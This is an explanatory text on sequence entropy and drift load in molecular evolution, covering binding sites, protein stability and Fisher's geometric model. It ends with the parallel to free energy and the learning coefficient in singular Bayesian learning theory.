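Take a site with ℓ = 10 positions. A sequence with h mismatches has a wrong letter at h of them, and each wrong letter can be any of three. The number of such sequences is

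Ω(h) = C(ℓ,h) · 3^h,

where C(ℓ,h) is the number of ways to choose h positions out of ℓ. Suppose that every mismatch lowers log fitness by the same amount s. The probability of having h mismatches is then proportional to Ω(h) · exp(−νsh), by the stationary distribution for rare mutations. The positions are independent, and at each one the right letter has weight 1 and the three wrong letters together have weight 3e^(−νs). The mean number of mismatches is therefore ℓ · 3e^(−νs) / (1 + 3e^(−νs)).

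| Mismatches h | Sequences Ω(h) | Entropy S | Share at νs = 0 | νs = 1 | νs = 3 | νs = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | <0.1% | 0.1% | 24.9% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 3.4 | <0.1% | 0.7% | 37.1% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 405 | 6.0 | <0.1% | 3.2% | 25.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3,240 | 8.1 | 0.3% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 17,010 | 9.7 | 1.6% | 18.4% | 2.6% | <0.1% |
| 5 | 61,236 | 11.0 | 5.8% | 24.3% | 0.5% | <0.1% |
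| 6 | 153,090 | 11.9 | 14.6% | 22.4% | 0.1% | <0.1% |
| 7 | 262,440 | 12.5 | 25.0% | 14.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 8 | 295,245 | 12.6 | 28.2% | 5.8% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 9 | 196,830 | 12.2 | 18.8% | 1.4% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 11.0 | 5.6% | 0.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| Mean h | | | 7.5 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

With s = 0.001, the last three columns correspond to effective population sizes of 500, 1,500 and 2,500. Over this fivefold increase in population size, the site goes from half wrong to nearly perfect.

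The 30 sequences with one mismatch are together more probable than the perfect sequence when νs is below log 30 ≈ 3.4. Each further mismatch adds less entropy than the one before (3.4 for the first, 2.6 for the second, 2.1 for the third), so the last remaining mismatch is the hardest for selection to remove.

Suppose instead that a site works equally well with up to two mismatches and fails completely with three or more. Only 1 + 30 + 405 = 436 of the 1,048,576 sequences work, about one in 2,400. Let s be the whole advantage of a working site. A population then has a working site half the time when νs = log(1,048,140 / 436) ≈ 7.8. This fraction rises abruptly, from 10% at νs ≈ 5.6 to 90% at νs ≈ 10.

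Beyond that point, stronger selection doesn't improve the site, because all 436 working sequences are equally fit. Of these, 405 have exactly two mismatches, so 93% of working sites are one mismatch away from failing, however large the population. Longer sites are also harder to maintain. With 15 positions and the same tolerance, 991 of about 1.07 billion sequences work, and the halfway point rises to νs ≈ 13.9.

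If fitness increases with occupancy, a real site lies between these two cases. The first mismatch lowers its occupancy only a little, as in the second case, but this small drop means that selection in large populations still somewhat favors a perfect site.

### When positions differ in importance

Positions in real binding sites differ in how much they affect fitness, and this changes how many sequences are nearly as fit as the best one. Kinney derived that number in a May 2026 preprint for landscapes in which log fitness is a sum of contributions from each position.

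Under selection of strength ν, the probability of finding a population at log fitness F is proportional to the number of sequences at F times exp(νF). Because each position's contribution to F adds to the others, the normaliser Z is easy to calculate, and it gives the average F at each ν. In a long sequence F stays close to this average, so the number of sequences there is about Z · exp(−νF), a result known as the saddle-point approximation. Increasing ν from zero gives the number of sequences at each F from that of the average sequence up to that of the best one.

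The behaviour near the peak comes from large ν. Suppose each position has only two possible letters, and call the log fitness lost by choosing the worse one the position's gap. At strength ν, only positions with a gap below about 1/ν still vary. If the gaps are spread smoothly, with a positive density p(0) at zero, the share of such positions is proportional to 1/ν. Each of them adds an entropy of order 1 and a shortfall in log fitness of order 1/ν. The total entropy is thus proportional to 1/ν and the total shortfall to 1/ν², so entropy grows as the square root of the shortfall. Writing D for the shortfall per position, Kinney's leading term is

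(log of the number of sequences) / ℓ ≈ π · √(p(0) · D / 3).

With more than two letters per position, the gap between the best and second-best letters plays the same role. The exponent is still 1/2, though the constant in front may change.

The exponent changes if the density of gaps is not finite and positive at zero. If the density behaves like gap^γ for small gaps, the exponent is (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). Many positions with tiny effects make γ negative and push the exponent below 1/2, so more sequences lie close to the top of the peak. If every gap has the same size, as in the mismatch model, log Ω(h) grows in proportion to h with a logarithmic correction, so the exponent is 1.

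Kinney tested the power law on two simulated landscapes and two from experiments. One of the experimental landscapes is for the 75-letter *lac* promoter of *E. coli*, whose variants drive transcription at different rates. The other is for GB1, a 55-amino-acid stretch of a protein that binds antibodies. The fitted exponent was about 0.53 for the simulated landscapes and about 0.40 for both empirical ones, which is consistent with an excess of positions with small effects. Over the top 26% to 34% of the range between average and maximal fitness, the power law was closer to the saddle-point count than the usual bell curve. Near the maximum, the bell curve overestimates the number of sequences by many orders of magnitude and predicts sequences fitter than the best possible one.

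Both empirical landscapes are additive models that Kinney fitted to the measurements, and the power law has three adjustable constants. The test therefore supports the law for realistic gap sizes, but it leaves out interactions between particular positions. Kinney lists the effect of these interactions on the number of sequences near the peak as unexplored. If fitness depends nonlinearly on the additive score, the exponent stays the same as long as fitness is still rising at the top, but a flatter top shortens the range over which the law holds. That range may be very short for a binding site that is already 99% occupied.

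The shape of the peak affects how much fitness a population loses to drift. In the regular case, doubling ν cuts this loss to a quarter. Some positions always have fitness gaps too small for selection to act on, and these account for most of the loss once the population is large. When every mismatch lowers fitness by the same amount, doubling νs from 3 to 6 cuts the mean number of mismatches from 1.3 to 0.07.

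### Reading fitness from real binding sites

If sites are at the steady state, we can infer the fitness landscape from their sequences. Suppose that, among many ten-base sites for one protein, 30% have one mismatch and 40% have two. There are 30 possible sequences with one mismatch and 405 with two, so each sequence makes up on average 1% of the sites in the first group and about 0.1% in the second. The ratio is about 10, so ν times the difference in log fitness is log 10 ≈ 2.3. The method gives ν times f, and separating them requires an estimate of the population size.

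Lässig applied this comparison to CRP, a transcription factor of *E. coli* with about 50 known sites. In the DNA between genes, the binding energies follow the distribution expected of random letters, except for an excess of strong sites. A mixture in which about 6 positions in 10,000 are functional sites fits the counts over the whole range of energies. Many programs that search for binding sites use the logarithm of the ratio between functional sites and background as their score. At steady state, this score equals νf up to a constant.

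Lässig estimated the binding energies from the letter frequencies at the same known sites, so the reasoning is somewhat circular. The good fit is weaker evidence than it would be with independently measured energies. Many functional sites also lie in a range where a sequence is about as likely to be background as functional.

Khatri and Goldstein cite genome-wide studies of binding energies in *E. coli* and yeast, which suggest that fitness is highest at the tightest binding and falls at an increasing rate as binding weakens. They caution that these fitness landscapes average over many sites that regulate different genes and so face different selection.

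### After a regulatory gene duplicates

With two proteins and two sites, the number of sequences can determine which network evolves. *Evolution of new regulatory functions on biophysically realistic fitness landscapes* models a transcription factor that responds to two signals and regulates two genes, and whose gene then duplicates. Fitness is highest if the first gene is on exactly when the first signal is present, and the second gene exactly when the second signal is. A gene that is wrongly off reduces fitness twice as much as one that is wrongly on.

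Each binding site and each protein's preferred sequence have 5 positions, and each mismatch between them weakens binding by 3 k_BT. Each protein can respond to both signals, one or neither. Together, these possibilities give about 1.8 × 10¹³ genotypes, grouped into six macrostates.

| Macrostate | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial | Two identical proteins respond to both signals and regulate both genes |
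| No Regulation | The signals do not reach the genes |
| One TF Lost | One protein regulates both genes and the other binds neither site |
| Partial | Each protein binds at least one site, but one still binds both or responds to both signals |
| Specialize Binding | Each protein regulates its own gene, but their responses to the signals are not yet specific |
| Specialize Both | Each protein responds to one signal and regulates one gene |

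"No Regulation" contains about 10,000 times as many genotypes as "Specialize Both", an entropy difference of 9.2. Each signal is present half the time, so a network that never switches on either gene loses s in log fitness, where s is the model's selection intensity. With ν = 2N, full specialisation overtakes no regulation at roughly Ns = 4.6. The calculated map broadly agrees, with no regulation under weak selection and only "Partial" networks maintained under somewhat stronger selection.

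Under strong selection, the outcome depends on how closely the two signals are correlated. A single protein that responds to both signals makes mistakes only when one signal appears without the other. If the correlation is ρ, these mistakes reduce fitness by about s(1 − ρ)/4, which falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. At Ns = 25, "Specialize Both" is the most probable outcome when the correlation is negative or weak, and "One TF Lost" is the most probable when it is strongly positive. Longer binding sites have more ways to fail, so they widen the regions of "No Regulation" and "Partial", but they do not move the boundary between "Specialize Both" and "One TF Lost".

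Fitness varies widely among the genotypes within one macrostate, so its average or median is a poor substitute for the full sum over genotypes.

The number of sequences also affects how long specialisation takes. If one protein loses its binding, its preferred sequence drifts and a working pair of protein and site has to evolve again almost from scratch, which takes far longer with longer sites. Populations that pass through "Partial" networks avoid this step, and the length of the site does not affect how quickly they specialise.

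This kind of selection may be hard to detect in real genomes. In the model, the preferred sequences of two specialised proteins match at about one position in five, and so do those of two proteins that evolve without selection.

### Small populations and their hybrids

Khatri and Goldstein used a simpler version of the mismatch model to study how new species arise. They represent both the protein and its site as strings of ten binary symbols, so the number of pairs with r mismatches is proportional to C(10,r) and peaks at r = 5. Log fitness is −κr²/2, where κ measures the strength of selection, and an organism with more than about 7 mismatches cannot live. They take ν ≈ 4N_e, which is correct when f is the contribution of one gene copy in an organism that carries two.

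Balancing fitness against entropy gives a most probable number of mismatches of 2/(νκ + 0.4). This is 4 in a small population with νκ = 0.1 and 1.4 in a population ten times larger, with νκ = 1. Log fitness is then 8κ below the maximum in the small population and about κ below it in the larger one, so the small population has about eight times the load in the same environment and on the same fitness landscape.

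When a population splits into two that no longer interbreed, the protein and its binding site keep evolving together within each population and continue to match. A hybrid can inherit the protein from one population and the site from the other, a pair that has not been under selection together. The mismatch between them changes at random, at first equally fast in small and large populations. But hybrids from small populations start closer to the lethal limit and reach it sooner.

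According to Khatri and Goldstein's formula, the chance that a given interacting pair fails in a hybrid reaches one in 100,000 after about 0.28/μ generations at νκ = 0.1 and about 1.4/μ at νκ = 1, where μ is the mutation rate over all the positions involved. They chose that threshold because a genome may contain around 100,000 interacting pairs, and one failure is enough to separate two species. In H. Allen Orr's widely used model, populations diverge neutrally and population size has no effect.

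The field evidence that Khatri and Goldstein cite is indirect. Cichlid fish in Lake Malawi, with effective populations of 100 to 10,000, became reproductively isolated within 1 to 10 million years. Domestic chickens, with effective populations of 100,000 to 1 million, can still produce hybrids with guineafowl after about 55 million years. This comparison is consistent with the prediction but doesn't isolate the effect of population size, because fish and birds differ in many other ways. The calculation starts both lineages from the single most probable number of mismatches, but Khatri and Goldstein note that small ancestral populations would have a broad range of starting points, which could change how quickly incompatibilities accumulate.

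### Why proteins are only just stable

Proteins work only when they fold, and most natural proteins are only marginally stable. Sequence entropy offers an explanation, as it does for binding sites with exactly two mismatches, because most sequences that fold well enough are barely stable enough to do so.

A simple calculation shows how stability should depend on population size. Let G be the energy, in units of k_BT, by which a protein favours its folded state. The folded fraction is 1/(1 + e^(−G)). If fitness is proportional to this fraction, log fitness is close to −e^(−G) for a stable protein. Suppose also that each extra unit of G divides the number of sequences by e^a, so that S falls by a. The free fitness −e^(−G) − aG/ν is then highest at

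G = log(ν/a).

Stability grows with the logarithm of the effective population size, so each tenfold increase in population size adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 k_BT. With a = 1, a population with ν = 10,000 would have G ≈ 9.2, and one with ν = 1,000,000 would have G ≈ 13.8. The growth is slow because the benefit of extra stability shrinks exponentially as G rises. A protein with G = 5 is already folded 99.3% of the time. If stable sequences become rarer at an increasing rate as G rises, stability grows even more slowly.

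*Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* treats a more detailed case with two kinds of stability, against unfolding and against misfolding, which may make proteins clump together. Both must increase with population size, whereas population size makes no difference in Kimura's strictly neutral model, where all working proteins are equally fit. Bacteria that live inside other cells have small effective populations, and computational comparisons suggest that their proteins are less stable than those of their free-living relatives. In experiments, viruses and bacteria that repeatedly pass through very small populations lose fitness, and recover part of it when the cells make extra chaperones, which help other proteins fold. These findings support the direction of the effect, but not specifically the logarithm.

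Mutation bias can also shift the balance. Genes rich in the letters A and T produce proteins that repel water more strongly. These proteins unfold less easily but misfold more easily. In the simulations, small populations were fittest with a mutation bias towards A and T, intermediate ones with a bias towards G and C, and large ones with almost no bias. Estimated population sizes of real bacteria were smaller for species with a strong bias in either direction than for species without one, as the model predicts. But the model assumes that mutations are rare, which is false in very large populations even for a single gene.

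## Traits near an optimum: the cost of genetic drift

In a small population, the fitness a binding site or protein loses depends on how many sequences lie close to the best one. For traits that vary continuously around an optimum, the loss depends on the population size, the number of traits and the shape of the fitness peak, but not on the strength of selection.

The rule comes from Fisher's geometric model, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The model describes an organism by k traits, such as the activity levels of k genes, and treats their values as the coordinates of a point. Fitness falls with distance from an optimal point. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction, so it can change every trait at once. The model leaves out genotypes and, as *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* notes, treats the traits as continuous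 and independent.

### Why the strength of selection cancels

Let r be the distance from the optimum, and let log fitness be f = −α · r², where α measures the strength of selection. Suppose mutation alone would leave a population equally likely to be anywhere in a large region around the optimum. When mutations are rare, the stationary distribution is then proportional to exp(−ναr²). Since r² is the sum of the squared deviations of the k traits, each trait independently follows a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on its optimum, with variance 1/(2να).

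The load is α times the average of r², which is the sum of k such variances:

load = α · k/(2να) = k/(2ν).

The average fitness lost to drift does not depend on the strength of selection. If α doubles, each squared deviation reduces fitness twice as much, but the average squared deviation is half as large. Likewise, a stiff spring and a soft one store the same average energy at a given temperature. With ten traits, drift lowers fitness by about 0.25% in a population with N_e = 1,000 and by about 2.5% in one with N_e = 100.

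Nourmohammad, Held and Lässig (2013), in *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics*, derive this load as k/(4N), which is k/(2ν) with ν = 2N. They explain that it does not depend on the details of the genes involved because a harmful change at one site tends to be offset by beneficial changes at others. *Cryptic Variation between Species and the Basis of Hybrid Performance* gives the same load per trait and lists exceptions. The load is typically twice as large if selection maintains several variants of a gene because the fitness of each depends on how common it is. It is smaller if most of the variation consists of rare harmful variants.

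The normaliser of the stationary distribution is the integral of exp(−ναr²), which equals (π/(να))^(k/2). Its logarithm is

log Z = −(k/2) · log ν − (k/2) · log α + (k/2) · log π,

minus the logarithm of the volume of the region, which is a constant. The derivative of log Z with respect to ν is the average log fitness, and here it is −k/(2ν), so the load comes entirely from the first term.

The optimum is the most probable single point, but a population is unlikely to be very close to it. The size of the set of points at distance r from the optimum is proportional to r^(k−1), so its entropy is (k−1) · log r plus a constant. The free fitness −αr² + (k−1) · (log r)/ν is highest where log fitness is (k−1)/(2ν) below its maximum. With ten traits, log fitness at the most probable distance is 4.5/ν below its maximum, close to the average load of 5/ν.

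### Flatter peaks cost less

A peak need not be quadratic. Let log fitness fall as α · r^Q, where Q = 1 gives a sharp point, Q = 2 the quadratic case and Q = 4 a flatter top. The points with a shortfall of at most ε lie within a distance of (ε/α)^(1/Q), so their volume is proportional to ε^(k/Q). The log normaliser now contains −(k/Q) · log ν, and its derivative gives

load = k/(Qν).

With ten traits, the load is 10/ν at Q = 1, 5/ν at Q = 2 and 2.5/ν at Q = 4. Populations drift further from the optimum on a flatter peak, but a larger share of the nearby points is almost as good. Halving the permitted shortfall in fitness divides the volume of trait space within it by 1,024 at Q = 1, by 32 at Q = 2 and by 5.7 at Q = 4. This volume scales as the shortfall to the power k/Q, and the learning coefficient in Bayesian learning theory is an exponent of the same kind.

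Doubling ν halves the load in Fisher's model, where all k traits keep varying but over a smaller range. The same doubling cuts the load to a quarter on Kinney's additive landscapes, where fewer positions vary as ν grows.

α has no effect on the load, but it affects which of two peaks a population is likely to occupy. If two quadratic peaks are equally high and one has half the α of the other, the population is 2^(k/2) times as likely to be at the wider peak. With ten traits, it is 32 times as likely, whatever the population size.

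If the peaks differ in Q, the odds also depend on ν. Suppose the sharper peak has Q = 2 and the flatter one Q = 4, again with ten traits and equal heights. The odds in favour of the flatter peak then grow as ν^(k/4), or about 316-fold for each tenfold increase in ν. If the sharper peak is higher by 0.001 in log fitness, these odds rise until ν = 2,500 and fall after that. Stronger selection can thus shift the odds toward the lower peak over some range before shifting them toward the higher one.

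### Estimating the number of traits in a virus

Because the load depends on k, we can estimate the number of traits by measuring the load at a known population size. Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007) proposed this estimate as a measure of an organism's complexity in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*. The number of genes is often a poor measure of complexity. For example, the multicellular green alga *Volvox carteri* has as many genes as its single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* (*The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*).

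Tenaillon and colleagues count a trait only if selection acts on it and some mutation can change it separately from the others. How tightly an enzyme binds its target and how fast it works count as one trait if every mutation that changes one also changes the other. The ability to digest lactose counts only where the organism may encounter lactose. This count is an "effective" number of traits, in the same sense as an effective population size.

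For organisms with one copy of each gene, their formula is

average fitness / maximum fitness = (1 − 1/(2N_e − 1))^(k/Q).

We get this formula by averaging fitness itself, instead of its logarithm, over the stationary distribution with ν = 2N_e − 2. In large populations, the logarithm of the right-hand side is close to −k/(Qν), the load derived above. The formula also holds if some traits matter more than others, or if mutations affect separate groups of traits. It matched simulated populations of 3, 10 and 100 individuals.

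The first virus they studied was ΦX174, which infects *E. coli*. They let it evolve for 450 generations at five population sizes and raised its mutation rate with a chemical so that it would approach equilibrium sooner. For the second, vesicular stomatitis virus (VSV), they used published results from populations kept at three sizes for about 40 generations. The maximum possible fitness was unknown, so they estimated it together with k/Q from how fitness changed with population size.

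They found k/Q = 45 for ΦX174 (95% confidence interval 42 to 49) and 10 for VSV (8 to 12). Putting these estimates into the formula gives the following average fitness.

| Virus | Effective population size | Average fitness as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| ΦX174 | 15 | 21% |
| ΦX174 | 50 | 63% |
| ΦX174 | 150 | 86% |
| ΦX174 | 500 | 96% |
| ΦX174 | 1,250 | 98% |
| VSV | 4 | 21% |
| VSV | 10 | 58% |
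| VSV | 60 | 92% |

Estimating k from k/Q requires a value for Q, which describes the shape of the fitness peak. In ΦX174, harmful mutations had similar effects in clones whose fitness differed by a factor of up to 300, which suggests that Q is about 1. Using Q = 1 for both viruses gives estimates of k of 45 for ΦX174 and 10 for VSV. With Q = 2, the estimates would be 90 and 20. ΦX174 has 11 genes and VSV has 5, although VSV's genome is twice as long. Two viruses are too few to establish that the number of traits increases with the number of genes.

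The confidence intervals assume that the model is right, but it may not fit these experiments exactly. The formula requires mutations to be rare enough that N_e times the mutation rate per genome is far below 1. ΦX174 had about 0.1 mutations per genome per generation, so this product was 1.5 in the smallest populations and 125 in the largest. If the extra mutations lowered fitness equally at every population size, they would affect only the estimated maximum, but an unequal effect would distort k/Q. The VSV experiments were short, but Tenaillon and colleagues treat them as near equilibrium because several populations showed no significant change in fitness.

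An independent method gives much smaller numbers. Guillaume Martin and Thomas Lenormand estimated the number of traits from how the effects of single mutations vary. Tenaillon and colleagues report that this method gives about 1 for VSV, 0.2 for *E. coli* and 2 to 3 for fruit flies. They object that the method assumes one mutation can affect all traits at once, and that measured mutation effects are unreliable, since two estimates of the average effect in VSV are 0.2% and 14%. These points may explain part of the gap for VSV, but they do not show which estimate is more accurate.

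A single number of traits may not describe a whole organism well. The later paper *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* finds that Fisher's model fits better when each gene has its own complexity. That comparison uses the effects of mutations, not drift load, so it does not directly test the estimates for the two viruses.

### Traits built from many sites

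The uniform neutral distribution is the least realistic part of the derivation, because some trait values can be produced by far more sequences than others. For example, suppose a trait depends on 100 sites, each with two possible letters, one of which adds 1 to the trait. About 10²⁹ sequences give a value of 50, but only about 3 × 10²⁵ give a value of 70. Mutation alone therefore produces a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 5.

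In *The statistical mechanics of a polygenic character under stabilizing selection, mutation and drift*, de Vladar and Barton (2010) study populations that carry several variants of each gene. They measure entropy relative to the distribution that drift alone would produce. Earlier researchers had calculated entropy as if all states of a population were equally likely beforehand, but drift alone makes some states more likely than others because it pushes the frequency of each variant towards 0 or 1.

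Suppose that the optimum of the 100-site trait is 70. Near the middle, the entropy of a value E is approximately −(E − 50)²/50 plus a constant, so the free fitness is

Φ(E) = −α · (E − 70)² − (E − 50)²/(50ν).

Let c = 25να, the log fitness lost one neutral standard deviation away from the optimum, in units of 1/ν. Setting the derivative of Φ to zero gives a most probable value of 70 − 20/(1 + 2c). Entropy thus moves the trait from its optimum towards the values that most sequences produce. The load comes partly from this displacement and partly from random variation around the displaced value.

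| Strength of selection c | Most probable value | Load from displacement × ν | Load from variation × ν | Total × ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 68.2 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Fisher's model predicts a total of 0.5 for one trait. The load is close to this value under strong selection, but under moderate selection it is several times larger and depends on c. If the optimum were 50, there would be no displacement and the load would never exceed 0.5/ν.

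*Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (Nourmohammad, Schiffels and Lässig, 2013) derives more general formulas, which reduce to these when mutations are rare. In simulations of a trait with 100 sites, an optimum of 70 and c = 5, the distribution of the trait agreed well with the theory. The log normaliser for the average trait in a strongly selected population contains −(1/2) · log c, which is the term from Fisher's model with k = 1, since c is proportional to ν.

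When mutations are rare and selection is strong, the log normaliser for the 100-site trait also contains a constant of −8. This is the entropy at 70 minus the entropy at 50, since roughly 3,400 times as many sequences have a trait value of 50 as have a value of 70. Strong selection therefore almost removes the effect of sequence numbers on the load, but a peak at 70 is still less probable than an equally high peak at 50 because fewer sequences produce it.

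If mutations are more frequent, individuals in the same population differ in the trait, and this variation adds to the load. Selection reduces this variation less than it reduces the differences between populations. In Nourmohammad, Schiffels and Lässig's model without recombination, the added load grows roughly as the square root of c once selection is very strong. The total load then rises with the strength of selection, so the rule that the load doesn't depend on that strength holds only for the part caused by drift of the population's average.

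Some traits, such as protein stability, have a fitness plateau instead of a single optimum, and entropy keeps them near the plateau's edge. *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* shows that their free fitness is again quadratic, with a peak close to the edge, so the results for a trait with an optimum also apply to these traits.

Even when selection holds a trait close to one value, many different sequences can produce that value. At c = 5, the standard deviation of the 100-site trait falls from 5 to 1.5, but about 10²⁶ sequences give a value of 68. Two populations that evolve separately will therefore have similar traits but, in the long run, very different sequences.

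### When the optimum moves

A moving optimum adds to the load because the population lags behind it. According to *Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (2014), this extra load grows in proportion to how fast the optimum moves. The extra load stays below the drift load as long as the optimum moves slowly compared with the rate at which drift changes the trait.

Drift can also help a population follow the optimum. De Vladar and Barton describe an infinitely large population in which 100 genes affect a trait whose optimum is in the middle of its range. The population can remain stuck with 51 variants that raise the trait and 49 that lower it. Rare variants keep the average trait near the optimum, but they make individuals differ more and so reduce average fitness. Drift makes it easier for a finite population to move from such a combination to a better one.

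## Free energy in Bayesian learning: loss against solution volume

The drift load in Fisher's model depends on the exponent k/Q. The learning coefficient λ is the corresponding exponent in parameter space. It determines how strongly the posterior favours a solution that fits slightly worse but occupies more volume.

Let U be a region of parameter space, such as a small ball around one solution. The evidence for U is

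Z_n(U) = ∫_U exp(−n · L_n(w)) · φ(w) dw,

where φ is the density of the prior and L_n is the loss on the n samples. The free energy of the region is F_n(U) = −log Z_n(U). The posterior probability of U is Z_n(U) divided by the evidence for the whole parameter space, so the odds between U and another region V are

P(U) / P(V) = Z_n(U) / Z_n(V) = exp(F_n(V) − F_n(U)).

A region whose free energy is lower by 1 is 2.7 times as probable, and one whose free energy is lower by 10 is 22,000 times as probable.

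### When the loss is shaped like a bowl

A statistical model is regular if distinct parameters always give distinct predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best parameters, w*. Close to w*, the loss is then approximately

L_n(w) ≈ L_n(w*) + ½ · (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at w*. With d parameters, the exponential in Z_n becomes a bell curve in d dimensions. Integrating it and taking minus the logarithm gives

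F_n ≈ n · L_n(w*) + (d/2) · log n − (d/2) · log 2π + ½ · log det H − log φ(w*).

Only the first two terms grow with n. The second does so because the bell curve's width in each direction is proportional to 1/√n. A hundred times as much data makes the curve ten times narrower in all d directions, which raises the free energy by d · log 10.

The approximation is good even for small samples. Suppose a coin with an unknown chance of heads lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses, and the prior is uniform. The exact free energy is 71.40, which is 2.08 more than n · L_n = 69.31 at the best single value, w = ½. The formula also gives a gap of 2.08, with ½ · log 100 = 2.30 from the growing term and −0.23 from the constants (sums and differences are computed before rounding).

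### Volume near a singular solution

Neural networks are not regular. For example, Levine points out that when one weight matrix has a column of zeros, the output does not depend on the matching row of the preceding matrix. Changing that row leaves the loss unchanged, so det H is zero and the formula for regular models does not apply.

Watanabe replaced curvature with volume. Let v(ε) be the prior weight of the parameters whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

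v(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1. A direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds ½ to λ, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and one in which it stays constant adds nothing. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so finding a solution whose loss is twice as close to the best loss takes λ more bits of information.

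Levine's smallest singular example has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and a loss of a²b². The loss is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. To find v(ε) under a uniform prior, let δ = √ε. The loss is at most ε wherever |ab| ≤ δ. If |a| is below δ, every b qualifies, and otherwise a fraction δ/|a| of the values of b does. Adding up over a gives

v(ε) = δ · (1 + log 1/δ) = √ε · (1 + ½ · log 1/ε),

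so λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 10⁻⁴, 5.6% of the square is near-optimal. For the regular loss a² + b² on the same square, the near-optimal set is a disc of radius 0.01, which covers only 0.008%. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the shares are 0.8% and 0.00008%, so the ratio between them has grown from about 700 to 10,000.

### Watanabe's formula

The volume law leads to the free energy in a few steps. Write K(w) for the excess loss, L(w) − L(w*), and ignore for a moment the difference between the loss on the samples and the expected loss. For any w, exp(−n · K(w)) is the probability that a random number T, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, is larger than K(w). Averaging over the prior therefore gives

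Z_n = exp(−n · L(w*)) × (average of v(T)).

The evidence is thus roughly exp(−n · L(w*)) times the prior weight of the parameters within 1/n of the best loss. Now put T = t/n into the volume law. For large n, log t is negligible next to log n, so the average of v(T) is a constant times n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

F_n = n · L_n(w*) + λ · log n − (m−1) · log log n + a term that stays bounded.

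Watanabe proved that the random difference between sample loss and expected loss changes only the bounded term.

For n = 10,000, the exact average of v(T) is 0.0495 for the loss a²b², close to v(1/n) = 0.056, and 0.0000785 for a² + b². If a model had one region of each kind, with equal minimum losses and half the prior weight each, the posterior would favour the singular region, a²b², by 630 to 1.

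Levine explains that, under the same conditions, a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the posterior has an expected error on new data about λ/n above the minimum. With λ = 5 and 1,000 samples, the excess is about 0.005 per sample.

Mathematicians can calculate λ by hand for only a few types of network. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive it for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Multiplying a unit's input weights by 2 and dividing its output weights by 4 leaves the network's output unchanged, so each unit has one free direction. With 10 inputs and 5 outputs, a unit has 15 weights but adds 7 to λ instead of 7.5. From 20 units on, λ stays at 137.5, because the network can produce every function of its type, and 275 numbers specify any such function. A network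 with 100 units has 1,500 weights, so λ is still 137.5, while half the number of weights is 750. These values hold for typical solutions and sufficiently varied data, and special solutions can have a lower λ.

A solution with a low λ is not necessarily simple in the everyday sense. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one parameter w between 0 and 1. The model outputs w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₂, the loss near w = 0 grows as w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. If they come from f₁, the loss near w = 1 is quadratic and λ = ½. If the average squared difference between the two functions is 1, 56% of the values of w come within 10⁻⁴ of the best loss when the data come from f₂, but only 0.13% do when they come from f₁. In this model, λ measures how precisely the data must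 set w. Lau and colleagues accept the critic Joar Skalse's point that it would be circular to explain why networks tend to learn simple functions by saying that they tend to learn solutions with a low λ.

### Where the more accurate solution takes over

Watanabe's formula applies to a single region as well as to the whole model, with a local learning coefficient (LLC) for each solution. Let A be a broad solution and B a more accurate one, with

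ΔL = L(A) − L(B) > 0 and Δλ = λ(B) − λ(A) > 0.

Ignoring the smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds of B over A is n · ΔL − Δλ · log n. The two are equally probable when

n* / log n* = Δλ / ΔL.

With Δλ = 5 and ΔL = 0.01, the right-hand side is 500 and n* ≈ 4,170.

| Samples n | Loss term n · ΔL | Volume term Δλ · log n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 1 for the broad solution |
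| 3,000 | 30 | 40.0 | 23,000 to 1 for the broad solution |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about even |
| 6,000 | 60 | 43.5 | 15 million to 1 for the accurate solution |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | 3 × 10²³ to 1 for the accurate solution |

The odds switch abruptly, from roughly 40 to 1 for the broad solution at about 3,750 samples to 40 to 1 for the accurate one at about 4,590. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, compare such jumps to phase transitions in physics and extend the formula to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The equation for n* has a second solution just above n = 1, but the formula is not valid for samples that small. If Δλ/ΔL is below e ≈ 2.7, there is no crossover, and the accurate solution is favoured at every n.

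When two solutions have equal loss, their free energies differ only in the volume term, and the odds for the solution with the lower λ grow as n^Δλ. With Δλ = 5, ten times as much data multiplies those odds by 100,000. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use this preference to steer training by changing the data so that an unwanted solution's λ rises, which should shift the posterior towards a wanted solution with the same loss. This works in practice only if gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours, and Watanabe's theorem does not guarantee that.

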